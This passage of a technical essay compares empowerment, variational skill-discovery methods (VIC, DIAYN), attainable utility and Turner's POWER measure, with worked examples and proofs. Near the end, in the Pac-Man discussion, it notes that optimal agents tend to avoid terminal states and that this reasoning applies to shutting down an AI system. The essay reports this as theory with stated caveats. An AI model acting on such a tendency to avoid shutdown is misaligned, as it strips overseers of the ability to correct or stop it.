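A VIC agent draws an "option", which is a policy that also decides when to stop, and follows it to a final state. From that state, a learned function q estimates the probability that the agent was following that option. The agent receives the reward log q − log p, where p is the probability of drawing the option. The agent adjusts its policy to increase this reward, while q is trained to estimate more accurately. In one test, the agent had 30 equally likely options in a grid world that pushed it in a random direction with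 probability 0.2 after each step. The agent learned options that led to different places, because this made it easier to identify the option from the final state.

The goals depend on what counts as an action. The original definition of empowerment uses fixed action sequences, whereas an agent following a VIC option can react to what happens on the way. In a noisy grid world with four rooms and options of 25 steps, an agent that couldn't react reached the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable states, and one that could react reached 45.9. Noise pushes an agent following a fixed sequence off course, so its final state is weak evidence of which sequence it chose.

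The learned goals also leave out whatever the agent can't influence. Gregor and colleagues built an environment that showed pairs of handwritten digits. The agent could change which digits appeared, but the handwriting was random. Out of 60,000² possible images, the agent learned to distinguish the equivalent of 99.5 states, close to the 100 pairs of digits it could choose.

Goals that change during training are hard to learn. Gregor and colleagues found that VIC worked with simple function approximators and few options. It failed with neural networks until they alternated between holding the reward fixed and holding the policy fixed. The reward also discouraged exploration. When the agent reached a new state, q had not yet learned which option led there and usually predicted the wrong one, so the agent received a low reward.

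In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) made the approach work on simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, rewards the agent with log q(z | s) − log p(z) at every state it visits rather than only at the last one, keeps all skills equally likely, and adds a bonus for acting randomly. Without any task reward, a two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. Two skills can be distinguishable even if their states differ only slightly, but a skill that acts randomly has to stay well away from the others to remain recognisable.

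Eysenbach and colleagues also worked out the best pair of skills for a square grid when the objective has no bonus for randomness. With one skill the agent moves around the top half, and with the other it moves around the bottom half, so the skill can be identified with certainty from any state. Splitting the grid into left and right halves is equally good. These goals are large regions rather than single states, and their size depends on how many skills the designer asked for.

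The reward's zero point matters here too, because without the term −log p(z) the reward would never be positive, and the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible.

DIAYN doesn't quite maximise empowerment because it keeps the skills equally likely, and reaching capacity can require uneven probabilities, as with the lamp that has two red buttons and one green. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried learning the probabilities and found that the effective number of skills fell by a factor of about ten. Skills that were already distinctive came up more often, so the others got hardly any training. They attribute this failure to VIC, but *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out that Gregor and colleagues had used fixed probabilities in their experiments. *IR-VIC* (2019), which builds on VIC to find useful sub-goals, also uses fixed probabilities.

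In these methods the goals vary less from state to state than the exact construction requires. DIAYN's q depends only on the current state, so a skill has the same meaning wherever the agent starts. VIC's q can depend on both the starting and final states, but in the experiments it depended only on the final state. The goals adapt to the environment during training and are then the same for every starting state.

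### How a fixed observer turns the reward into distance

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy that takes a goal as an extra input. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of a maze where every position can be a goal. The usual reward is the negative of the agent's distance from the goal. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) showed that this reward is the variational reward with one choice of q.

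Let z be a point in the same space as the states. The observer always guesses that the agent was aiming for roughly where it ended up, and describes the uncertainty by a normal distribution centred on the state s with a fixed standard deviation σ. The logarithm of a normal density is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so

log q(z | s) − log p(z) = −‖z − s‖² / (2σ²) + terms that don't depend on s

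The agent can't influence the terms that don't depend on s, so it maximises the reward by getting as close as possible to z. No part of q changes during training, so these goals are fixed, and their average attainable utility can't reproduce empowerment. Choi and colleagues note that the bound is generally very loose for such a q, but the agent learns reliably because its reward doesn't keep changing.

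Other choices of q give other rewards. If q assigns probabilities to a finite list of skills, the method is essentially DIAYN. In VISR, a method by Hansen and co-authors, z is a direction, and q is a bell-shaped distribution over directions centred on a learned feature vector of the state. The logarithm of q is proportional to the dot product of z and the feature vector, so the reward is higher the further the features point in direction z. DISCERN, by Warde-Farley and co-authors, uses states, such as images, as goals and learns how to measure the similarity between them.

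Choi and colleagues also tested an almost fixed observer, a normal distribution centred on the state with a learned standard deviation for each dimension. The agent moved a point in two dimensions, with a strong random wind along the second. The learned standard deviation was 0.368 for the calm dimension and 1.648 for the windy one, so an error in the calm dimension reduced the agent's reward much more. In a version with ten dimensions, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm dimension faster than an agent with fixed standard deviations. The first agent had not been told that this dimension was more important. The goals shifted towards what the agent could control, as the exact construction predicts.

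A more flexible observer can give a tighter bound, but it can also produce arbitrary goals. Choi and colleagues trained a neural network as the observer for 20 skills in a two-dimensional space. It identified the skill correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, but the regions it assigned to the skills had jagged boundaries. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the nearly random movements of the untrained agent. Limiting how sharply the network's output could change made the regions smoother, and the skills remained about as easy to tell apart.

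## Does empowerment measure performance on the worst-case goal?

Empowerment exactly equals a worst-case loss. Suppose an agent chooses how to behave before it knows its goal, an adversary then picks the goal, and the agent is penalised for changing its behaviour. The agent's empowerment is the smallest loss it can guarantee, so an agent with more options loses more. The reward an agent can guarantee when an adversary picks the goal is a different quantity. It can be the same whether the agent controls a reliable switch or a coin toss decides the outcome, even though only the switch gives the agent any empowerment.

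### Capacity as a radius

Suppose someone holds down one button of the noisy switch at p = 0.1, and a clerk records a long series of outcomes as compactly as possible. If the clerk knows which button it is, they can use a code suited to a 0.9 to 0.1 split, which needs 0.469 bits per outcome. Otherwise, they can plan for an even split, which needs 1 bit per outcome. The extra 0.531 bits are the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the even split, and they equal the switch's empowerment.

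Any other plan does worse in its worst case. If the clerk plans for "up" 60 per cent of the time, the number of extra bits falls to 0.326 when someone is holding the up button but rises to 0.794 when they are holding the down button.

The same is true of every channel:

Emp(s) = min over q of max over a of D(P(· | a) ‖ q)

where q can be any distribution over outcomes. Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko published this result in 1979, in work on data compression. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits Csiszár with the geometric interpretation. If each action's outcome distribution is a point and KL divergence is the distance, empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the points.

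As before, let π* be a mix of actions that achieves the capacity, and p* the overall distribution of outcomes under it. For any q, the average over π* of the actions' divergences from q is Emp(s) + D(p*‖q). At least one action therefore diverges from q by Emp(s) or more, so no ball can have a radius smaller than Emp(s). No action diverges from p* by more than Emp(s), which is the same optimality condition that the goals built from actions rely on, so p* is the centre of the ball.

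The proof also shows that the average extra loss under π* is at least Emp(s) whatever the clerk plans for, so the worst case isn't an unlucky exception. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) cites a stronger result by Merhav and Feder about coding sequences of symbols: the code with the lowest worst-case loss is also close to the best possible for most other sources.

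Ji and colleagues apply the identity to agents that choose among whole policies. The points are then the distributions over future states that the agent can bring about from its current state, and a state has high empowerment if the smallest ball containing these distributions is large. In one of their grid worlds, a key at the top of a hallway gives access to extra cells. An agent that seeks high empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room. The middle of the room is different from the centre of the ball, which is a distribution over states.

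The same number can describe both an average over goals and a worst case, so a worst-case formula doesn't by itself show that a measure is about the worst goal. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* proves the identity for a family of divergences. One of them is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the first distribution's probability of an outcome and the second's. With that divergence, the radius is the order-infinity capacity, which ranks states by the average chance of reaching a random target.

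### A game against an adversary

In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues interpreted the radius in terms of goals. They asked how an agent should prepare for a task it will learn about only later. Each policy produces a distribution over the states the agent visits, and mixing policies mixes these distributions. The set of achievable distributions is therefore a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and for every reward function at least one corner is optimal.

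We can describe their theorem as a game with three moves:

1. The agent picks an achievable starting distribution ρ.
2. The adversary sees ρ and picks any reward function R.
3. The agent sees R and moves to an achievable distribution ρ′.

The agent's loss is

[best(R) − E_ρ′(R)] + D(ρ′‖ρ)

where E_ρ′(R) is the expected reward under ρ′, and best(R) is the highest expected reward that any achievable distribution gives. The part in square brackets is the regret, the reward that the agent misses by not doing the best thing for R. The last term is the price of moving. The theorem states that

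min over ρ of max over R of min over ρ′ of the loss = max I(policy; state)

The right-hand side is the empowerment of an agent that chooses among whole policies. The best starting distribution is the average of the policies' state distributions, weighted by the mix of policies that achieves this empowerment. The agent can start from this distribution by drawing a policy from the mix and following it.

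On the noisy switch at p = 0.1, the agent does best to start by pressing the two buttons equally often. The adversary can then do no better than to announce one of the two goals built from the switch's actions, such as the one that gives 0.848 bits for up and −2.322 bits for down. Here are three of the agent's possible replies to this goal.

| Chance of "up" after the move | Regret (bits) | Price of moving (bits) | Loss (bits) |
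|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 1.268 | 0 | 1.268 |
| 0.7 | 0.634 | 0.119 | 0.753 |
| 0.9 (always press up) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The best reply is to go all the way, and the loss is then the switch's empowerment.

### Why the loss equals the radius

The agent can keep its loss down to the radius by starting at the centre of the ball. Whatever R turns out to be, the agent can then move to the best achievable distribution for R. This leaves it with no regret, so its loss is just the penalty for moving, which is at most the radius because the ball contains every achievable distribution.

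To see that the adversary can force a loss at least this large, take any start ρ, and let ρ⁺ be the achievable distribution furthest from it. The adversary announces the reward

R = log(ρ⁺/ρ)

for each state. The expected reward under ρ⁺ is D(ρ⁺‖ρ), so best(R) is at least that much. For any ρ′ that the agent might choose, the price of moving minus the expected reward is

D(ρ′‖ρ) − E_ρ′[log(ρ⁺/ρ)] = D(ρ′‖ρ⁺)

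The loss is therefore at least D(ρ⁺‖ρ) + D(ρ′‖ρ⁺). The second term is never negative, and the first is at least the radius because ρ⁺ is the point furthest from ρ. If ρ⁺ gives some state probability 0, a large finite penalty again works almost as well as a reward of −∞.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove the theorem in a different order. They first work out the agent's best reply, which is to multiply the starting probability of each state by e^R and rescale the results to add up to 1. Then they find the worst reward and apply the result of Gallager and Ryabko. They derive the formula for the reply without requiring that the agent be able to achieve the new distribution. The theorem still holds, because the two-part argument above uses only achievable distributions.

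### More options mean a larger loss

An agent at a dead end has a loss of 0. It has only one option, so it has nothing to regret and never has to move, even if the adversary makes the dead end as unpleasant as possible. An agent that can reach any of eight outcomes with certainty has a loss of 3 bits. An agent that could choose where to face the adversary, and wanted only to keep this loss small, would go to the dead end.

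The theorem is no reason to do this, because it takes the agent's situation as given and covers only how to prepare for an unknown goal in that situation. Maximising the mutual information finds the preparation that minimises the loss, and the maximum equals the loss that remains.

Empowerment also doesn't measure the agent's reward after subtracting the penalty for changing its behaviour. Under the adversary's reward on the noisy switch, pressing up gives the agent an expected reward of 0.531 bits, but the penalty is also 0.531 bits, which leaves 0. The difference can't exceed 0 at any level of empowerment, because it equals −D(ρ′‖ρ⁺).

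Without the penalty for moving, the loss would be 0 in every state, because the agent is told the goal before it acts. With the penalty, the adversary can make the rewards so large that the agent has to move all the way to the best corner, and the loss is then just the penalty for getting there. Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance therefore gives the radius under that measure, which is generally not empowerment.

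Suppose the penalty is total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The radius is then 0.375 for the noisy switch at p = 0.125 and 0.25 for the jamming switch at e = 0.5. Empowerment ranks them the other way round, with 0.456 bits for the noisy switch and 0.5 bits for the jamming switch. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total-variation radius is the worst-case regret of an agent that has to commit before it learns the goal and can't change afterwards.

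The theorem's connection between empowerment and goals depends on a particular penalty for changing behaviour, and that penalty comes from a model of learning, not from the goals.

### How realistic is the price?

Eysenbach and colleagues offer two reasons for the KL term. It could stop the agent from overfitting to a few noisy samples of the reward, or it could represent the effort of learning the new task. Under the second interpretation, the agent's update is equivalent to one step of natural gradient descent, a learning rule that measures the size of a step by how much a distribution changes, in this case the distribution over states the agent visits.

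They acknowledge that this makes adaptation look too easy, and call their model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". Their agent moves directly and exactly from one distribution over states to another. A real agent has to explore to learn how its actions affect the states it visits, estimate the results from limited data, and adjust its policy's parameters. They also assume that the agent can represent every possible policy. A neural network might not be able to, which could leave holes in the polytope or split it in two.

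Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, object to using the average of all learned skills as the starting point for a new task, because most practical methods start from one of the skills. They therefore propose a "worst-case adaptation cost". For each reward function, they compute the KL divergence of the nearest learned skill from the best achievable distribution. The worst-case adaptation cost is the largest of these divergences over all reward functions.

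By this standard, maximising mutual information may not be enough, because several sets of skills can achieve the same maximum without being equally useful. In the ring of four lamps, each button lights either its own lamp or the next one with equal probability. An agent that learns all four buttons and an agent that learns only the first and third both have 1 bit of mutual information if they use their buttons equally often. If the goal is to light lamp 2 or lamp 3, the second button always succeeds, but the agent that knows only the first and third buttons succeeds half the time with either.

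Yang and colleagues suggest choosing between such sets by how easily an observer can tell the least distinctive skill from the rest. They prove that a higher score on this measure could lower the worst-case adaptation cost if there are many states and the best distribution for the new task is far from the average of the skills.

### The reward an agent can be sure of

A more direct way to measure performance on the worst-case goal is to find the lowest attainable utility across all the goals. This assumes that the agent learns its goal before it acts and faces no penalty for changing its behaviour. We have to restrict the goals, because an adversary who could penalise every outcome could lower the result without limit.

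When each goal is to reach a particular state, the worst-case goal is the state the agent is least able to reach. If any state is out of reach, the agent's worst-case attainable utility is 0. In a deterministic world with 1,000 possible outcomes, an agent that can bring about 999 of them gets 0, and so does an agent that can bring about only one. The first agent's empowerment is 9.96 bits, while the second's is 0 bits.

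Another possibility is to let the adversary divide a total reward of 1 among the outcomes in any way, as long as no reward is negative. The lowest attainable utility is then

min over R of max over a of Σ P(y | a) · R(y) = max over π of min over y of p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of outcome y under the mix of actions π. The two sides are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In words, the agent can be sure of the probability of the least likely outcome, after it has chosen its actions to make that probability as high as possible.

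On the noisy switch, the adversary gives each position a reward of 1/2. The agent then gets 1/2 whatever it does, even if the switch is perfectly reliable. The adversary can't force it below 1/2, because the agent can press the buttons equally often, which makes each position come up half the time. A coin the agent can't influence gives 1/2 for the same reason.

In the table, the goals for the jamming switches include the jam, and the goals for the other devices concern only up and down.

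| Device | Empowerment (bits) | Worst target-state goal | Worst division of a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch stuck at "up" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncontrollable coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noisy switch, p = 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reliable switch | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jamming switch, e = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jamming switch, e = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Neither column ranks the devices in the same order as empowerment. The jamming switch that fails half the time scores higher in both columns than the one that fails one time in ten, because it jams more often. The score in the last column is higher when all outcomes are equally likely, which a fair coin achieves without any agent.

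### The goals that the best skills leave out

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent that learns the policies maximising mutual information generally won't have a good policy for every goal. The policies it learns all lie at corners of the polytope, but under a regularity condition there are at most as many of them as there are states, while the number of corners can be exponentially larger. With ten states and four actions, for instance, the agent would learn at most ten policies, but there can be as many as 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, each best for some reward function.

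The limit comes from counting equations. All skills in use are equally far from the centre of the ball, so each one adds an equation. With n states, the unknowns are the radius and the centre's n − 1 free coordinates (probabilities add up to 1), and more than n equations in n unknowns usually have no solution. The regularity condition rules out coincidences in which more corners are at the same distance. Yang and colleagues drop this condition and draw a three-state case with five corners at the same distance, but three of the five are enough to achieve the maximum. The number of skills in use can also be lower than n, as in the three-state worlds where Eysenbach and colleagues found only two.

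An example with three outcomes shows what can get lost. One action produces outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The centre of the ball is the average, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and each action's divergence from it is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0.447 bits

which is the empowerment. Now add a third action, "hedge", with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its divergence from the centre is only 0.064 bits, so it lies well inside the ball and leaves empowerment at 0.447 bits. But it doubles the agent's best chance of producing C, from 0.1 to 0.2. A third action with probabilities 0.305, 0.305 and 0.39 would nearly quadruple that chance and still lie inside the ball, at 0.423 bits from the centre. Order-infinity capacity does register the hedge, rising from 0.766 to 0.848 bits.

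The game shows why this action doesn't affect empowerment. If the goal is C, an agent that starts at the centre needs 0.064 bits to move to the hedge, so it loses at most that much, however large the reward. The adversary can cause a much larger loss with goals that favour A or B. The worst-case loss depends only on the points farthest from the centre, so adding options closer to the centre doesn't change it.

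An agent that starts from a learned skill is much further from the hedge. Each of the two skills diverges from the hedge by 0.5 bits, which is the worst-case adaptation cost that Yang and colleagues define. An agent that simply picks the better of its two skills for the goal produces C only 10 per cent of the time.

Adding an action can leave empowerment unchanged only if the other actions can already produce all of its outcomes. Otherwise, its divergence from their centre is infinite, so adding it always raises empowerment.

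Training for longer or allowing more skills doesn't help because, as Yang and colleagues point out, maximising mutual information never discovers a corner that lies inside the ball. Eysenbach and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first, counting the agent's actions as part of the outcome, still found only three of the six corners in one example. The second, rewarding the agent for one combination of state and action at a time, failed in another example because none of the resulting policies was best for the goal of being in either of two particular states.

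Yang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Their objective is the sum of these distances between all pairs of skills. They prove that the skills that maximise it also lie at corners, and that the objective can discover more corners. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a further version that repeatedly maximises a projected form of the objective. Yang and colleagues show that this version can in theory discover every corner.

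*Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) gives a similar motivation for METRA, another method that uses Wasserstein distance. Maximising mutual information encourages only skills that an observer can tell apart, so the agent may not prioritise covering the state space.

In the example with three outcomes, suppose the outcomes are all 1 apart and the agent can learn three skills. If it learns all three actions, the distances between pairs of skills total 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.5. If it learns only the first two actions, one of them twice, the total is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4, so the agent learns the hedge. But someone has to choose the distances between outcomes, which empowerment doesn't require. If we treat C as the same place as A, both choices give 1.4, and the agent no longer has any reason to learn the action that is best for producing C.

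## Does attainable utility averaged over broad rewards turn into empowerment?

Averaging attainable utility over more goals, or over a longer future, does not turn it into empowerment. The best argument that it does is that agents with almost any long-term goal start by gaining options, which tends to raise both measures. But a longer horizon reduces the utility lost to delay without changing how average attainable utility weighs one set of options against another. Where every step is reversible, a longer horizon also makes each measure almost the same in every state.

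### The argument from long horizons

People with very different ambitions often begin in the same way, by earning money, learning useful skills and staying alive. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Since 2022, some advocates of AI systems that empower people have used it to argue that if a goal lies far enough in the future, the best plan for it begins by gaining as much control as possible, whatever the goal is. On this view, an assistant that knew nothing about a person's values could still serve them by maximising the person's empowerment.

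Suppose the person's utility is the sum of γᵗ · u(state at time t) over all future times t. Advocates claim that the best plan for empowerment and the best plan for u become the same as γ approaches 1. They accept that this is only an approximation when γ is below 1, and that it misses what people want in the short term. They would have the assistant learn those short-term wishes separately, which they expect to be the easier task.

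A small example shows which part of the argument is correct. An agent has ten equally likely goals, each a different place. It can enter a nearby room with exits to two of the places, or walk ten steps further to a hub with exits to the other eight, and it can't go back. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is γ, average attainable utility is 0.2 for the room and 0.8 · γ¹⁰ for the hub. At γ = 0.8, the hub's value is only 0.086, so an agent that doesn't yet know its goal should choose the room. At γ = 0.99, the hub's value is 0.723. Above about γ = 0.87, average attainable utility ranks the hub higher, as does empowerment, which is 3 bits for the hub and 1 bit for the room.

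Two differences remain however patient the agent is. First, if its goal is one of the two places beyond the room, it should choose the room at every γ. Second, the value of the hub approaches 0.8, the share of goals it serves, rather than the logarithm of the number of exits. This changes how gambles are ranked. With ten equally likely targets, a coin toss between one exit and nine gives higher average attainable utility than four sure exits, but empowerment ranks the four sure exits higher. That choice involves no delay, so a higher γ can't remove the disagreement.

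Critics of the argument also objected that an assistant that valued only a person's options would want the person to accumulate resources and never spend them. In the example, an agent that leaves the hub for its chosen place and stays there goes from 3 bits of empowerment to 0, even though it wanted the hub for exactly this purpose. The advocates replied that spending often exchanges one kind of option for another, as when money spent on an evening with friends strengthens the friendships. They conceded that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception. The objection applies equally to an assistant that maximises average attainable utility, because average attainable utility also falls when the person settles in one place for good.

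Some people also want fewer options. A protester who chains herself to a tree deliberately gives up the ability to walk away. More patience doesn't change this, because if a goal rewards only a dead end, the dead end is the best place to be at every discount rate.

### What "most goals" means

Turner and colleagues come closest to proving the argument, though their result covers most goals rather than all of them. They take any goal distribution and swap which states get which rewards, in every possible way. They then count how many of the resulting distributions give one state more POWER than another.

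Suppose there are three states. One is a dead end, and at another the agent can stay or move to the third and remain there. A goal assigns the rewards 0, 1 and 5 to the states, one each, so there are six possible assignments. The dead end has more POWER in the two that give it the 5, and the state with a choice has more in the other four.

More generally, for any two states A and B, if the options at A include a relabelled copy of every option at B that could be strictly best for some goal, then A gets at least as many votes as B. This holds at every discount rate, so where the symmetry is exact, the tendency doesn't depend on a long horizon.

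Counting relabellings treats them all equally, but Turner and colleagues note that some are more likely than others to describe a real agent's goals. The designers of an AI system, for example, usually try to specify a good reward function. The count also compares only two states at a time. Suppose three states lead to one, two and three outcomes, with no outcomes shared and a different reward for each. The state with two outcomes ranks above the state with one in 2/3 of relabellings, and the state with three ranks above the state with two in 3/5. But both are true in only 1/3 of relabellings, so only that third matches empowerment's full ranking of the three states.

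When outcomes are uncertain, the option that most goals favour may depend on the kind of goal. If each goal rewards a single outcome, the noisy switch at p = 0.2 does better than the jamming switch at e = 0.5 for "up" and "down" but worse for "jammed". If each goal rewards every outcome except one, the jamming switch does better for two of the three goals. Neither switch contains a relabelled copy of the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their symmetry conditions hard to meet. Empowerment still ranks the jamming switch higher, at 0.5 bits compared with 0.278 for the noisy one.

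### How patience flattens POWER

If an agent can undo its steps, being in the wrong place costs it little. Turner and colleagues prove a precise version of this for two states s and s′ that the agent can move between in one step with certainty. When all rewards lie between b and c, the two states differ in POWER by at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

The reason is that an agent at s can always go to s′ first and then do whatever is best from there. Therefore

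POWER(s) ≥ (1 − γ) · mean of R(s′) + γ · POWER(s′)

Rearranging gives

POWER(s′) − POWER(s) ≤ (1 − γ) · [POWER(s′) − mean of R(s′)]

and the expression in square brackets can't exceed c − b. The same argument works in the other direction. With rewards between 0 and 1, neighbouring states therefore differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by at most 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

In a corridor of three cells, suppose the agent can step left, step right or stay, and each cell is equally likely to be its target. From the middle it can reach any target in one step, so its POWER is 1. From an end, the far cell is two steps away, so its POWER is (2 + γ)/3. The difference is (1 − γ)/3, which is 0.033 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0033 at γ = 0.99. In total discounted reward, before the rescaling, the middle's advantage is γ/3. An agent that starts at an end loses at most a third of one step's reward on average, because it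 can walk to the middle.

Empowerment also evens out across states as its horizon grows. With one step, the middle cell has 1.585 bits and an end has 1 bit. With two steps, the agent can reach all three cells from anywhere, so every cell has 1.585 bits. This weakens the argument from long horizons, since the two measures agree in the limit in a reversible world because each gives every state the same value.

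Differences in POWER between states remain where the agent can't go back. As γ approaches 1, rewards along the way stop mattering, and POWER depends only on where the agent can end up, such as a state where it can stay or a loop it can repeat. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings reachable. For most relabellings of any reward function, an agent that maximises average reward per step avoids immediate death, even though few of those reward functions resemble the game's score. The same reasoning applies to shutting down an AI system, if shutdown is a final state in the model. The argument from long horizons is strongest in these cases, but the theorem covers only optimal agents in finite, fully observed worlds, and Turner and colleagues caution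 that it doesn't prove what real AI systems would do.

### When gaining options is a detour

Even when both measures favour the same action, most goals may favour another. Turner and colleagues prove this with an example where one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

These numbers come from a layout in which three towns, A, B and C, lie along a one-way road, and a traveller can settle in any of them. The north road leads to A, from which the traveller can go on to B and then C. A shortcut leads straight to B, from which the traveller can reach only B and C. Each town has an independent reward between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. The POWER of A is 3/4, the expected best of three rewards, and the POWER of B is 2/3, the expected best of two. Over two or more steps, A has 1.585 bits of empowerment and B has 1 bit.

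A traveller who knows the rewards should take the north road only if A is the best town, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, going through A wastes a step. The shortcut is therefore the better choice two-thirds of the time, but the north road gives more reward on average. When B or C is best, the shortcut gives an average of 0.375 more reward, but only once. When A is best, it gives an average of 0.25 less at every step from then on. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a median and a mean.

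This weakens the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek empowerment, since those agents know what they want. It is a weaker objection to using empowerment in an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants. Like a traveller who has to choose a road before learning the rewards, that assistant should keep A within reach. The conflict disappears at a fork where the two roads lead to entirely separate sets of final states and one set contains a copy of the other, because the road to the larger set then tends both to give more POWER and to be optimal.

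### Three small worlds

Turner and colleagues also compare the two measures in three small deterministic worlds where they think empowerment gives the wrong answer. In the first, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an even or odd number of steps, so it never settles on one value as the horizon grows.

On a wheel with a hub and four points on its rim, an agent must move at every step, either from the hub to any rim point or from the rim back to the hub. If it starts at the hub, it can be at any of the four rim points after an odd number of steps, but only at the hub after an even number. The hub's empowerment therefore alternates between 2 bits and 0, and does not converge as the horizon grows. With independent uniform rewards, the hub's POWER is (0.8 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ), which converges to 0.65 as γ approaches 1.

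The problem comes from the fixed horizon, not from measuring control by information. If the process stops at random, as in the variant that Ji and colleagues use, the agent has a probability of γ/(1 + γ) of being on the rim when it stops. Its position shows which choice it made only if it is on the rim, so empowerment is 2γ/(1 + γ) bits, which approaches 1 bit as γ approaches 1.

In the other two worlds, the agent passes through an intermediate state and then reaches a final one. The smallest version has two states at each stage. In the "committed" world, each intermediate state leads only to the final state on its own side. In the "free" world, the agent can go from either intermediate state to either final state. Both worlds have two possible positions after one or more steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But if a goal rewards the left intermediate state and the right final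 state, the agent can collect both rewards only in the free world.

With independent uniform rewards, POWER registers the difference.

| Discount rate (γ) | POWER, committed | POWER, free | Empowerment, both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.665 | 0.667 | 1 |

The gap closes as the agent becomes more patient, because it passes through the intermediate state only once. The gap also disappears if the goal is to reach one of the four later states, each equally likely to be the target. The agent can reach any single target in either world, so POWER is 0.5 in both at every discount rate. The example therefore counts against empowerment only if an agent can care about more than one state along its path.

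### Counting whole trajectories

Turner and colleagues suggest a possible repair: measure the capacity of the channel from policies to whole trajectories instead of final states. The policies are stationary, meaning the agent chooses its action in the same way whenever it is in the same state. If the policies are also deterministic, the committed world has two possible trajectories and the free world has four, so the repaired measure gives 1 bit and 2 bits respectively.

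But the repaired measure also counts trajectories that aren't uniquely best for any goal. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, where it can stay or go back. It has three trajectories: staying, moving once, and alternating forever. Alternating is never strictly better than both of the others, because its discounted visits to the two states are a weighted average of theirs. Including it raises the trajectory capacity from 1 bit to 1.585 bits but doesn't change POWER, which depends only on the best trajectory for each goal.

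Such trajectories can reverse a ranking in larger worlds. For example, a cluster of three states, where the agent can move from any state to any other or stay put, allows 11 trajectories under stationary policies, including those that pass through other states before settling into a loop. A junction with ten exits, each to a different final state, allows only ten.

| Measure | Cluster of three | Ten exits |
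|---|---|---|
| Trajectory capacity (bits) | 3.459 | 3.322 |
| Empowerment over final states (bits) | 1.585 | 3.322 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.75 | 0.909 |

Ordinary empowerment agrees with POWER here, but the repair makes them disagree. Turner and colleagues mention the repair only briefly. They prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because its definition already uses optimal value. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says only that POWER "seems better".

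Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of trajectory capacity in which the agent can react to everything it has seen, and they show how much irrelevant control this measure can include. A robot can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven toggles. At each step the person can flip any one toggle or do nothing, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits in total, but they can't reach any of their four goals. The second interface freezes the board and lets the person reach any one of the goals. It allows 13 trajectories, one for each goal and arrival time plus one for doing nothing, or 3.70 bits.

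The board still scores higher when we count final states instead of trajectories, with 64 final arrangements (6 bits) against five final states (2.32 bits). Average attainable utility would also be higher for the board under a broad goal distribution, such as one where every final state under either interface is equally likely to be the target. It is higher for the helpful interface only when the goal distribution is concentrated enough on what this person wants.

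### Options an agent could never find

One critic of the argument from long horizons imagined a person at a box that encrypts whatever they type and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Different inputs lead to different futures, so the person's empowerment is enormous, but the person doesn't know which input would produce a future they want. Average attainable utility has the same defect because its definition assumes the best policy for each goal, and for every future the box can produce, some policy types the input that leads to it.

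Turner and colleagues recognise this problem in their own measure. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually come up with for each goal, given what it knows.

The example has two branches and a huge number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the measures are as follows.

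| Measure | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1.585 |
| POWER, best policies | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| POWER, rare actions unknown | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Empowerment and ordinary POWER both favour the branch that offers this agent less. Heitzig and Potham's own measure uses a model of what people would actually do, and they make the related point that empowerment, by contrast, corresponds in a sense to fully rational actors.

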